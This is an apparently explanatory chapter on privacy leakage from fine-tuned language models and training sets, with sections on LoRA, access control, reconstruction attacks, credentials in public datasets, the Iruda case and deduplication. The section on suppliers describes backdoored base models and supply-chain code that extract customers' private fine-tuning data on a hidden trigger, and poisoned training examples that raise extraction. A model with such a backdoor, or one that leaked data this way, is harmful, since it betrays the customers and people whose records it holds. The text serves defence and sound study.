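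Many companies don't change all of a model's weights during fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned version is:

W = W₀ + α × BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the change. Training adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k, which is far fewer because the rank r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million.

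Fine-tuning with LoRA usually leaks much less than full fine-tuning. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs and sampled 1,000 outputs from each. When each training passage was repeated 20 times, plagiarism-detection software flagged more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's outputs as paraphrases of the training text, but almost none of the LoRA model's. The prompts contained no part of the training passages, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker who knows how a record begins. The LoRA models may also have learned less, since full fine-tuning scored highest on the task.

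Two other comparisons address that second objection. In *SOFT* (2025), researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to the same performance with both methods, and LoRA still protected better against membership inference, although higher ranks could leak more. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports less memorization with LoRA at similar accuracy throughout the training of Llama 3.2 3B.

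LoRA's privacy advantage over full fine-tuning shrinks in larger models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the share of training records that a test detected while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut that share by a factor of 55 for GPT-2, from 82.6% to 1.5%, but only by a factor of 6 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

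LoRA also has enough capacity to store phone numbers. In one configuration that Szep and colleagues tested, it trained 5.6 million parameters. If the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to LoRA, those parameters could hold about 20 million bits, or some 600,000 ten-digit phone numbers. The booking bot leaked its notes even though the researchers had trained it with LoRA.

The type of task may matter too. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) found large differences between tasks, with more memorization in summarization and dialogue than in classification. The results for names in inputs don't follow this pattern.

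Stopping training earlier is a simple way to reduce memorization with either method. In the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, the later training steps increased memorization but barely improved accuracy. An engineer who tracks only accuracy would miss that increase and have no reason to stop earlier.

How exposed a record is can depend on both when it appears in a fine-tuning run and how the learning rate changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each redacted record in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, the median exposure was 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 respectively. When the learning rate fell towards the end, as it does in many training runs, the figures were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. The last figure was low because the final steps barely changed the weights.

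### Suppliers and contributors who want the data

A dishonest supplier can prepare a base model so that, after a customer fine-tunes it on private data, the supplier can extract that data through the ordinary chat interface. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that this works on models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a realistic test, the supplier recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 user messages word for word, and up to 94.9% if it knew the first word of each. The preparation didn't lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks, so good scores don't rule out tampering.

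People who contribute training examples can also increase leakage, and a company that trains on customers' messages lets every customer contribute. Furukawa and Oprea added 50 specially written examples to roughly 5,000 legitimate ones, and the share of other people's questions that they could extract from Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The filters they tried missed most of the added examples.

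The customer can check several things before fine-tuning:

- **Where the model came from.** A copy downloaded directly from a developer that the company trusts is safer than a modified version from an unknown account.
- **What the loss covers.** The attack on users' messages depends on a loss computed on those messages, so restricting the loss to the replies should remove its basis. It doesn't protect personal data in the replies.
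- **Whether the model comes with its own code.** *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a supplier whose code runs inside the customer's training process and marks secrets for later theft. If loading the model requires a setting such as "trust_remote_code=True", the company is about to run the supplier's code and should read it first or choose another model.

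The company can also fine-tune a trial copy of the model on made-up tickets and try to extract them. A high recovery rate is a good reason to reject the model, but a low rate doesn't show that it is safe, because a supplier can make the model reveal its training data only in response to a request that the company is unlikely to try. Extra training doesn't remove this behavior, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that more epochs could make the theft more successful.

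## How disclosure by a model differs from disclosure by a database

If the stranger had got Ilse Varga's phone number from the ticket database, the company's engineers would look for the faulty permission, correct it, and check the log to see which other customers' tickets the stranger had opened. Because the number came from the assistant, they have no faulty permission to correct and no record of opened tickets.

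### One ticket in two places

| | Ticket database | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | In one row, which a query can find by its ticket number | In weights that also encode many other tickets |
| Who may read it | The accounts that the access rules allow | Anyone who may use the model |
| What a query returns | The stored text, an empty result or a refusal | A likely continuation, memorized or not |
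| How sure the attacker can be | Certain that this is what the company has on file | Only as sure as repeated sampling and outside checks allow |
| What the logs show | Which account read which rows, if the company records this | Prompts and outputs, with no link to any ticket |

The second row matters most for access control. A database can check each record against a rule such as "agents may read tickets from their own region" before returning it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, a 2025 paper on access control in language models, gives the example of a query that returns an answer for a clinician but fails for an office clerk. A language model has no built-in way to identify who is asking. A developer can put the user's role in the prompt, but that only adds text for the model to continue, and no program checks the role against a list of permitted readers before using the weights. *Permit*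 (2026) calls getting models to follow fine-grained permissions a core open challenge.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that fine-tuning removes the boundaries between groups of readers. In their example, an employee called Bob is not allowed to read the HR department's pay policies. If his employer fine-tunes a model on them and lets Bob use it, he may learn the policies by asking it a question, perhaps without meaning to.

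Their remedy is to let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. Under this rule, the broadband company could have given its model to the support agents, who can all read the tickets, but could not have put it on a public website.

The rule is harder to apply when permissions overlap. Suppose Ana may read documents 1, 2 and 3, Ben may read 1 and 2, and Chloe may read 2 and 3. A model for all three people can train only on document 2, while a model trained on all three documents can serve only Ana. A model for Ana and Ben can train on documents 1 and 2. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a search for a large set of people and documents in which every person may read every document. Finding the best set can take too long in a big organization, so they use a shortcut that starts from existing access lists. Microsoft, their employer, offers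 a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product. The method protects documents only as well as those lists do, and in many companies the lists let far too many people open a file.

An attacker also has less reason to trust a model's answer than a database's. A database with no ticket for Varga returns an empty result, while the assistant may guess. NIST warns that models may assign extracted details to the wrong person, so even a phone number that comes up repeatedly could belong to another customer, and the attacker might have to call it to find out.

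The company has a similar problem when it investigates. Its chat log contains the stranger's prompt and the reply, but nothing that connects the reply to a ticket. Bhatt and colleagues point out that tools that scan outputs for sensitive patterns can't determine whether an answer came from training data that the user is barred from reading. A ten-digit number looks the same whether it is Varga's or the company's own helpline. Searching the chat logs for phone numbers from the tickets would miss a reply that paraphrased a complaint. If the attacker has a copy of the weights, there are no chat logs to search.

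### The 2019 taxonomy of failures

Did the stranger gain unauthorized access to anything? Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard addressed this question for eleven kinds of deliberate attack. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, marked whether each one violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization". They answered no for seven and yes for four, including these:

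| Attack | Violates the traditional notion of access? |
|---|---|
| Model inversion: recovering private features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | No |
| Model stealing through queries | No |
| A malicious provider recovering a customer's training data | Yes |
| Exploiting an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow | Yes |

The taxonomy has no separate entry for extraction. Extraction fits best under model inversion, a term the taxonomy uses loosely enough to include recovering private training data.

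In a longer version of the table, Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that model inversion and membership inference require no special privileges. The attacker uses the same interface as a legitimate user, and only the content of the queries is unusual. A malicious provider, by contrast, is a trusted party who misuses its access. But they add that there "may or may not" be an access problem in this case, depending on the provider's contract with the customer, so the summary table's "yes" is weaker than it looks. For example, the supplier of a tampered base model extracts the data through the ordinary chat interface, so the "yes" depends on the supplier's betrayal of trust, not on how it retrieves the data.

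The taxonomy also marks model inversion and membership inference as breaches of confidentiality, which it defines as keeping a system's data, algorithm and model accessible only to authorized parties. This is consistent with marking the same attacks as not violating access rules if the two labels refer to different parts of the system. The stranger was allowed to query the model, so the query broke no access rule, but was not allowed to read the ticket, so revealing it breached confidentiality.

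The researchers had tried out an earlier version of the taxonomy with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organizations and governments. They "frequently observed" that software developers and lawyers equated machine-learning failures with traditional attacks such as data exfiltration (the theft of data from a system), but they don't report how common this mistake was. It could easily misdirect an investigation, because an engineer who assumes that someone stole the tickets will change passwords and look for an intruder while the assistant keeps giving out the number.

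In *Warning Signs* (2019), Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues trace the confusion to older ideas of data protection, in which harm begins when someone gets access to the data or to the software that holds it. A model can cause the same harm without that access because it may represent its training data long after training. Most attacks still require the model's output, so they count limits on who can see that output among the simplest and most effective defences.

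### Shostack's objection

In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack objected to the access column. He called it "a poster child" for the usefulness of diagrams, because the answers depend on a system that the taxonomy doesn't show.

Shostack's example is an attack in which someone adds noise to an X-ray so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal. The taxonomy classifies this attack as requiring no special privileges. But in his sketch of such a system, the hospital keeps its X-rays in an image store, and an attacker needs write permission to put an altered X-ray back. Altering the file is also tampering, one of the traditional threats in STRIDE. He suggests either showing the system and the attacker's place in it or defining "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely.

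His test is easy to apply to extraction. In the broadband company's system, tickets pass from the database to an exported training set, then to the training program, which produces the weights. A server runs the model and sends its replies to the chat window. Access rules protect the database, the training set and the server, but anyone may use the chat window.

| Where the attacker is | What the attacker does | Access rule broken |
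|---|---|---|
| At the public chat window | Prompts the assistant | None |
| Inside the company, allowed to use the assistant but not to read tickets | Prompts the assistant | None |
| At home, with weights that the company published | Computes the most likely number | None |
| At home, with weights copied from the private server | Computes the most likely number | The rule protecting the server |
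| At the chat window, with a stolen copy of the redacted ticket | Uses the copy to write a better prompt | The rule protecting the copy |

Shostack is right that a single "yes" or "no" per attack isn't enough. The two attackers at home run the same computation on the same weights, but only one of them has broken an access rule. The taxonomy's "no" is still correct for the stranger at the chat window. The diagram also shows how the number got out without anyone breaking a rule. The company opened the model to the public, which gave strangers a way to reach data from the tickets even though the database's rules still barred them.

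### How Microsoft rates the two kinds of disclosure

The distinction affects how urgently a security team responds. Microsoft extended its severity ratings for security flaws to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The version of the ratings in use in mid-2026 has a category called inferential information disclosure, for flaws that let someone use the model itself to infer information about training data, weights or other users' inputs. If the attacker gets the information another way, such as through a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft applies its older category of information disclosure.

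Varga's number would therefore belong in the new category if someone obtained it through the chat window, and in the old one if they read it in exported tickets stored in an open folder. Stealing a model could involve both, because copying the weights from open storage is ordinary disclosure, but getting the number out of them arguably still means inferring it from the model.

A flaw counts as inferential disclosure only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy, but the guide sets no threshold. It describes reconstruction as producing a sufficiently accurate copy of a record, when doing so would have been impossible without the model. A phone number printed in a public directory therefore wouldn't qualify. Ordinary disclosure needs no such test because a database row is already an exact copy.

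The ratings have changed considerably since Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's earlier guidance for security reviews:

| Attack on confidential training data | 2019 guidance | Current guide |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | No security rating | Moderate |
| Inferring a missing attribute | No separate entry | Important |
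| Recovering training records through queries | Important, or Critical for personal data | Important |

Microsoft's 2019 guide classified membership inference as "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and put the company's privacy staff in charge of any response. Marshall and colleagues reasoned that the attacker learns only whether a record was in the training set, and that the training data stays undisclosed. That reasoning makes sense for most support tickets, but not for a model trained only on the records of patients with HIV, where membership reveals the diagnosis. The current guide treats membership inference as a security flaw but still rates it below reconstruction.

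The severity rating for reconstruction of personal data has moved the other way, from Critical to Important. The earlier guidance is still online, so a security team could easily use the outdated ratings. A companion article by Marshall and colleagues now lists the threats without ratings and refers readers to the newer guide for them.

The current rating is also lower than the one for a comparable database flaw. Microsoft has a separate guide for online services, which classes customer data as "Highly Confidential" and rates a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data as Critical. If Varga's ticket falls in that class, the same stranger reading the same text would have found a Critical flaw in the database but only an Important one in the model. (A phone number on its own might rate lower in either case. The online guide gives Moderate as an example for an interface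 that leaks usernames or email addresses.)

Neither guide explains the difference, possibly because a missing database check may expose all 200,000 tickets at once, while extraction takes effort and usually recovers only some of them. Uncertainty about the answer is a weaker reason, since the guide has already excluded attacks that can't reach sufficient confidence. The guide also rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, one level above the reconstruction of the confidential records inside it. That order may suit a company protecting its investment, but Varga would probably rate the reconstruction higher.

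### Databases that return only statistics

The comparison so far applies to databases that return rows. Databases that return only counts, totals and averages can also leak individual records, even when every permission is correct.

Suppose the broadband company lets analysts query its salary database, but only for averages over at least ten people. An analyst wants to know what the newest of the 50 people in the support department earns. She asks for two averages:

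- The average salary of all 50 people is $52,000, so their total is 50 × $52,000 = $2,600,000.
- The average salary of the 49 who joined before this month is $51,700, so their total is 49 × $51,700 = $2,533,300.

The difference, $66,700, is the newest employee's salary. This is a differencing attack. In general, if a is the average for n people and b is the average for the same group without one person, that person's salary is:

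salary = n × a − (n − 1) × b

The minimum group size doesn't help, because both groups are large. Rounding helps a little. If the database rounds averages to the nearest $100, each average may be off by up to $50, so the totals may be off by up to $2,500 and $2,450. The analyst then knows only that the salary is between $61,750 and $71,650, which may be precise enough for her purpose.

*A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, 2011) gives a medical example. Someone could query a database for the number of people with the sickle cell trait, then for the number of people not named X who have it. The difference between the two counts reveals whether X has the trait. Encrypting the database wouldn't help, Dwork notes, because the "privacy compromise arises from correct operation of the database".

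The obvious fixes have weaknesses too. The database could check each new query against earlier ones and refuse any that, combined with them, would reveal a person's data. But in general this takes too much computation, and a refusal can itself reveal the answer. The database could instead add fresh random noise to each average, but the analyst can repeat her query and average the results. If the noise has a standard deviation of $1,000, averaging 10,000 answers reduces the error to about $10. Giving the same noisy answer to a repeated query doesn't solve this, because she can word the query differently, and in a rich enough query language no program can recognize every equivalent wording.

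According to *QueryCheetah* (2024), researchers had published as early as 1979 combinations of queries that defeated a ban on queries about small groups. More recent work, including *QueryCheetah*, automates the search for such attacks.

### The Dinur–Nissim reconstruction result

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how far such attacks can go when every answer contains some error. They considered a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for a customer who is behind on bills and 0 for one who isn't. A query names any set of people S, and the true answer is the number of 1s among them:

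A(S) = sum of dᵢ over all people i in S

When queried about a set S, the database returns the true answer A(S), plus or minus an error of at most E. Dwork reports that an attacker who can query every possible set can reconstruct the whole database with at most 4E bits wrong.

The attacker collects all the answers, then goes through every possible database and discards any whose counts differ from an answer by more than E. The real database always survives, so at least one candidate remains. The attacker picks any survivor, and the proof shows that it must be close to the real one:

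1. Take the set of people whose true bit is 0. The true count is 0, so the database's answer is at most E.
2. The survivor's count for this set is within E of that answer, so it is at most 2E. The survivor therefore has at most 2E wrong bits here.
3. The same argument applied to the people whose true bit is 1 gives at most 2E more wrong bits, for a total of 4E.

With 1,000 customers and errors of up to 2, the attacker gets at least 992 customers right. But the attack requires asking about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, a 302-digit number, so nobody could carry it out in practice.

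Their second result needs far fewer queries. If the errors are small compared with √n, roughly n × log² n queries about random sets can reconstruct nearly all of the bits. For 1,000 customers, √n is about 32, and n × log² n is about 100,000 with logarithms to base 2. These figures show only the scale, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows and leaves out constant factors. NIST credits later work with reducing the number of queries from exponential, but Dwork attributes this result, too, to Dinur and Nissim.

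If the 1,000 customers were a random sample from a much larger population, the count would vary from one sample to another by something on the order of √n. Analysts would like the noise added for privacy to be smaller than this sampling error, but reconstruction works when the noise is that small.

The attack requires that the database answer a very large number of queries, that the attacker be able to ask about arbitrary groups, and that the errors stay small. An office that publishes twenty fixed tables meets only the last requirement. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the result assumes strictly bounded noise and that many different databases may fit the same published statistics. The second point is fair for a few tables, but it doesn't weaken the theorem, because with enough answers every database that fits is close to the real one. Later results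 also relax the assumption of strictly bounded noise. Dwork describes an attack that uses weighted sums instead of simple counts, needs only a number of queries proportional to n, and still works when more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong, provided that the others are accurate.

The US Census Bureau considered the risk serious enough to run a large-scale study of reconstruction from its own published data. According to NIST, the study led the bureau to use differential privacy in its 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one record.

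NIST puts attacks on statistical databases in the same family as attacks on machine-learning models, and the attackers are in a similar position. Dwork observes that the attacker on a statistical database is also a legitimate user, to whom the database is meant to give information, whereas an eavesdropper on an encrypted message isn't supposed to learn anything from it. Someone who attacks a model through a chat window is also a legitimate user. Both attackers may query a system that computes its answers from records they may not read, so checking their permission to query it doesn't protect the records.

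But the salary analyst has to combine two answers, while the assistant may reveal Varga's number in one. The salary database's owner knows exactly how each answer depends on the rows, and can work out in advance which pairs of averages would reveal someone's salary. The broadband company can't do this calculation for its fine-tuned model, so it has to estimate the risk by trying to extract the tickets itself.

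## Personal data and live credentials in training sets

A model can't memorize Ilse Varga's ticket unless someone puts the ticket into its training set. The broadband company did this when it exported its own database without removing names and numbers. Developers of larger models mostly train on text and images that other people have collected. A private record may therefore pass through several organizations before any model trains on it, and each has a chance to keep it out of the training data.

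### Web crawls and the CommonPool audit

Many public training sets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Common Crawl doesn't filter out personal information, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so whoever builds a dataset from it is responsible for doing so.

CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, drawn from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and released in 2023. Its curators ran a face detector over the images so that the download program blurs faces by default, but they didn't search for identity numbers or contact details. They warned in the documentation that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be in the collection.

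*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) measured some of what remained. In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the collection. They used software to read any text in the images and flag possible personal data, then checked the flagged items by eye because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers. They found passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with the holder's name and security code showing.

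They counted résumés more systematically. A keyword search led to 3,634 images that they could still download, and 805 of these showed a legible document that wasn't an obvious fake. For 168 of the 805, they found a public profile or news item that shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, city and graduation year. Since the sample is a thousandth of the collection, they would expect about 168,000 such résumés in the whole collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number of résumés is probably higher, because the keywords were English and the count leaves out anyone without a public profile.

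To test the blurring, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and found faces in 1,445 where the curators' detector had found none. They looked at all 1,445, and 854 showed real people. That is 0.854% of the sample, which implies about 109 million images in the whole collection, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of these images contained faces smaller than 400 square pixels, so many of the people would be hard to recognize from the face alone. But 52 of the 854 also had a name in the caption or the picture.

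These figures describe the collection, and a model trained on it may never output most of the items counted. Hong and colleagues couldn't establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, but it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, which was used to train Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion returned one woman's photograph when given only her name.

CommonPool's curators published web addresses and captions, not images, so each user has to download the images from the web. If someone takes a photograph down, later users get the caption but not the image. In the April 2025 download, 21.4% of the links failed, about a fifth of them because the site refused access. But taking a picture down doesn't help if another site has copied it. The researchers traced one social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy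 on a different site.

The download program also doesn't check a website's current robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Since 2023, many sites have added rules to this file against collecting material for AI. Common Crawl follows the file, but the snapshots behind CommonPool are older than many of those rules. The download program follows only tags on individual images, so updating robots.txt alone has no effect on it.

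### Working keys in public code

Programs that use cloud services need credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and programmers sometimes leave them in the code. If they publish the code in a public repository, a dataset builder may collect it with millions of other files. Anyone who finds a credential can test it by trying to log in.

Truffle Security, a company that sells secret scanning, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, but it counted only credentials it had verified as live, which is much stricter than counting strings that look like keys.

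The credentials included 8,594 database logins, 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 349 GitHub tokens, 223 of which gave full permission to change the owner's code. Many others gave access to little of value. The median database on one popular system held only 2.8 megabytes, and names such as "test" and "myfirstdatabase" were common. However, Ayrey reports that one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people, and promises a separate account of it.

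About 23% of the credentials were in The Stack, a large collection of public code, and datasets derived from it. Credentials can also come from ordinary web pages. An earlier scan by the same company found nearly 12,000 secrets in Common Crawl, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*. Other dataset builders filter or combine these collections and publish the result with the keys still inside, which is why 44% of the working credentials were in more than one dataset. A scan before each publication would have caught many of them.

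Hugging Face scans uploads with Truffle Security's program and emails the uploader about any working credential. When a dataset contains someone else's key, the email doesn't reach the key's owner, and the uploader can delete the key from the dataset but can't cancel it. Every cloud key and database login that Truffle Security could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher.

A credential in a public dataset is exposed even if no model memorizes it, because anyone can download the dataset, search it for keys and log in. Training can expose the credential a second time, through the model. Copying across datasets makes this more likely, because a developer who combines several of them may train on the same key many times.

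### A cloud key pasted into a chatbot

Chat logs are a newer route into training sets. Ayrey describes a case in which someone pasted code containing an Amazon cloud key tied to a Brazilian lending company into a chatbot. The conversation went into LMSYS-Chat-1M, a published collection of chatbot conversations, and other people copied it into their own datasets, resulting in about 18 copies. The key still worked when Truffle Security tested it.

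One user pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into ChatGPT. That conversation went into WildChat, a public collection, and the key spread from there to 1,131 datasets.

The users could have replaced the keys with placeholders, and an effective scan for credentials before publication would have found the keys. After publication, deleting one copy leaves the others, so the owner has to revoke the key, which makes every copy useless. Varga has no equivalent remedy. She could change her phone number, with some trouble, but she couldn't change her date of birth or a medical diagnosis if a dataset contained it. A missed check before publication is therefore harder to repair for personal data than for credentials.

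### Iruda and the reuse of private messages

Varga gave the broadband company her number so that someone could call her back, and the company later used the number to train a model. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, also trained a model on text that people had provided for another purpose, but that text was far more intimate.

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. People submitted their conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk, and Science of Love gave them dating advice in return. The company used these messages to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. The Korea Times (2021) reported that Iruda disclosed app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers.

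South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated the company and in April 2021 fined it 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, messages from around 600,000 users went into training, so the fine was about 15 cents per user.

Scatter Lab argued that users had consented, since the apps' login terms mentioned "new service development". The commission found that nobody could have expected from this phrase that their private messages would be used to develop and run a chatbot, so the company had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the company had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. The other people in these conversations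 may never have used either app.

The commission's findings also contradicted the company's account of how it had cleaned the data. Asia Economy's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed* quotes Scatter Lab as saying it had removed names and deleted all digits. But the commission found that the company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages without trying to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It would also be hard to explain how Iruda could give out bank account numbers if the company had deleted every digit.

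Scatter Lab had also posted AI models on GitHub with 1,431 supposedly pseudonymized messages, meaning nobody should have been able to tell whose they were without additional information. The messages still contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and details of people's gender and relationships. English accounts disagree on whether the locations were precise enough to identify a neighbourhood. The commission ruled that publishing the messages was illegal because such details could identify someone. Similarly, a neighbour could still recognize Ilse Varga if the broadband company deleted "Varga" from her ticket but left "Ilse", her street and the broken router.

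The leaks from Iruda are weak evidence of memorization, because Iruda selected each reply from a database of stored messages, whereas the help assistant composes its replies token by token. Scatter Lab had loaded the database with 100 million messages from women in their twenties, so an address in a reply could have come from a stored message rather than the model's weights. The company decided to discard both the database and the model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

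In June 2025, a Seoul court ruled for the users who sued Scatter Lab, rejecting the company's arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymized and that the training counted as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and the company appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

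Scatter Lab needed to compare the new use with what it had told people when it collected their messages. Some developers now require this kind of check before training. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a practitioner describes accepting only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract. The same person complains of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data". That objection is fair for web pages, but it is weak when a company wrote the terms itself.

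### Records of origin

Suppose the broadband company learns that its assistant has given out 555-0147. If its engineers kept a copy of the training set, they can search it for the number, but they can't tell from a matching line alone where the line came from. To trace it, they need provenance, a record of how the company obtained each source and on what terms.

| Question after the leak | Record that would answer it |
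|---|---|
| Which training examples contain the number? | An exact copy of the training set |
| Which tickets did they come from? | A ticket identifier that stays with each example through processing |
| What had the company told the customer? | The terms in force when it collected the ticket |
| Which other models trained on the ticket? | A list of the dataset versions used in each training run |
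| Who else has a copy? | A log of exports and downloads |

The second record is the easiest to lose. Developers combine thousands of sources, cut the text into tokens and pack the tokens into equal-length blocks, which removes the connection to individual contributors. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that preserves this connection so that an engineer can find every training line from a given author. It works only where the source already identifies the author, as GitHub and Wikipedia's editing software do. Such an index also links people to their text, so the company would have to protect it like the tickets.

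General documentation can't replace a record of where each item came from. CommonPool's documentation correctly warned of sensitive data, but nobody could use the warning to find a particular passport. Tracing images back to their sources afterwards is unreliable. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had records for only 70 of the 168 résumé addresses. When Hong and colleagues found a page behind a login screen, they often couldn't tell whether the screen had been there when the crawler visited.

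*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), another study of CommonPool, recommends recording the web page where each image appeared. Owners express refusals in copyright notices, watermarks and image metadata, and searches of these channels found largely separate sets of images. A curator who checks only one will therefore miss most of the refusals found through the others.

Even complete provenance records can't prove which copy a model learned from if Varga's number was both in her ticket and on a public web page.

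### The dispute over public text

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that publicly accessible text is not necessarily intended for the public. This answers developers who, as they often do, defend web crawls by saying that the text was already public, so a model does no further harm by repeating, for example, a phone number that a search engine can find. Someone else may have posted the text, as with leaked emails or a home address published to harass the person who lives there. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) adds that people may also post something for use in one particular context.

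The reply rests on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. Hong and colleagues found a news photograph whose caption named a high school student attending a queer event. The student had given an interview and submitted the picture for the article, and probably didn't expect it to be used as training data. Scattered facts also have some protection because they are hard to find, which legal scholars call practical obscurity. A crawler that gathers them into one collection removes that protection, even if every page was public.

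The objection that the data was already public is strongest for text that its subject meant everyone to read, such as a company's helpline number, because a model that repeats the number adds almost nothing to what a search would show. The objection is much weaker for a leaked medical record, or for a page that its author has since taken down, because the model may keep repeating the contents. Contextual integrity handles these cases well, but it is hard to apply to billions of pages because a crawler doesn't record what each author intended.

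Laws also differ on public personal data. EU data-protection law covers it, while California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, with conditions. For material that people posted themselves, for example, a company needs a reasonable basis for believing that they lawfully made it public. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping can't meet this standard, which is a plausible reading of the statutes but not a court ruling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a June 2025 US ruling that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that ruling concerns authors' copyright, not the privacy of the people they write about.

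Curators can remove records such as strangers' credit card numbers without first settling the whole dispute. They can't find out what every page's author intended, but these records aren't suitable training data in any plausible setting.

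## What deduplication, scrubbing and filtering achieve

To keep a record out of a training set, an engineer first has to find it. Deduplication finds text that occurs more than once, scrubbing finds strings that resemble personal data or credentials, and filtering drops whole documents because of where they came from or what they contain. Ilse Varga's ticket could pass through all three steps with her phone number intact.

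### Finding exact repeats

Comparing every document with every other is too slow. For C4, a public collection of 360 million web pages, it would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, avoid this by joining all the documents into one long string and building a suffix array. This is an alphabetical list of every stretch of text that runs from some position to the end. Their example is the word "banana":

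| Entry, in alphabetical order | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The entries "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word, starting at letters 2 and 4. Sorting brings repeated text together, so a program can find it in one pass down the list. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the program cuts the shared passage from one of them and keeps the rest.

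This method misses any repeat shorter than 50 tokens. It also misses a repeated 90-token passage with one word changed in the middle, because neither half is long enough to match. In one collection of news sentences that Lee and colleagues cleaned, 90% of the examples had fewer than 50 tokens, so the method couldn't have matched them even if they were identical. It would miss many of the broadband company's tickets for the same reason, since they average 50 tokens.

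### Finding near-copies with MinHash

MinHash compares whole documents by the short word sequences they contain. Take two tickets, "router drops connection since Tuesday" and "router drops connection since Monday". If a program cuts each into pairs of neighbouring words, the tickets share three pairs and contain five different pairs in total. Their similarity, called the Jaccard index, is:

J = shared pairs / all different pairs = 3/5 = 0.6

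To avoid computing this for every two documents, the program gives each document a short fingerprint. A hash function turns each word pair into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same pair:

| Word pair | Found in | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| router drops | both tickets | 42 |
| drops connection | both tickets | 17 |
| connection since | both tickets | 88 |
| since Tuesday | first ticket | 63 |
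| since Monday | second ticket | 29 |

The program keeps only the smallest number for each ticket, which here is 17 for both. Each of the five pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the tickets agree whenever a shared pair gets it. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/5, the same as the Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate of the similarity.

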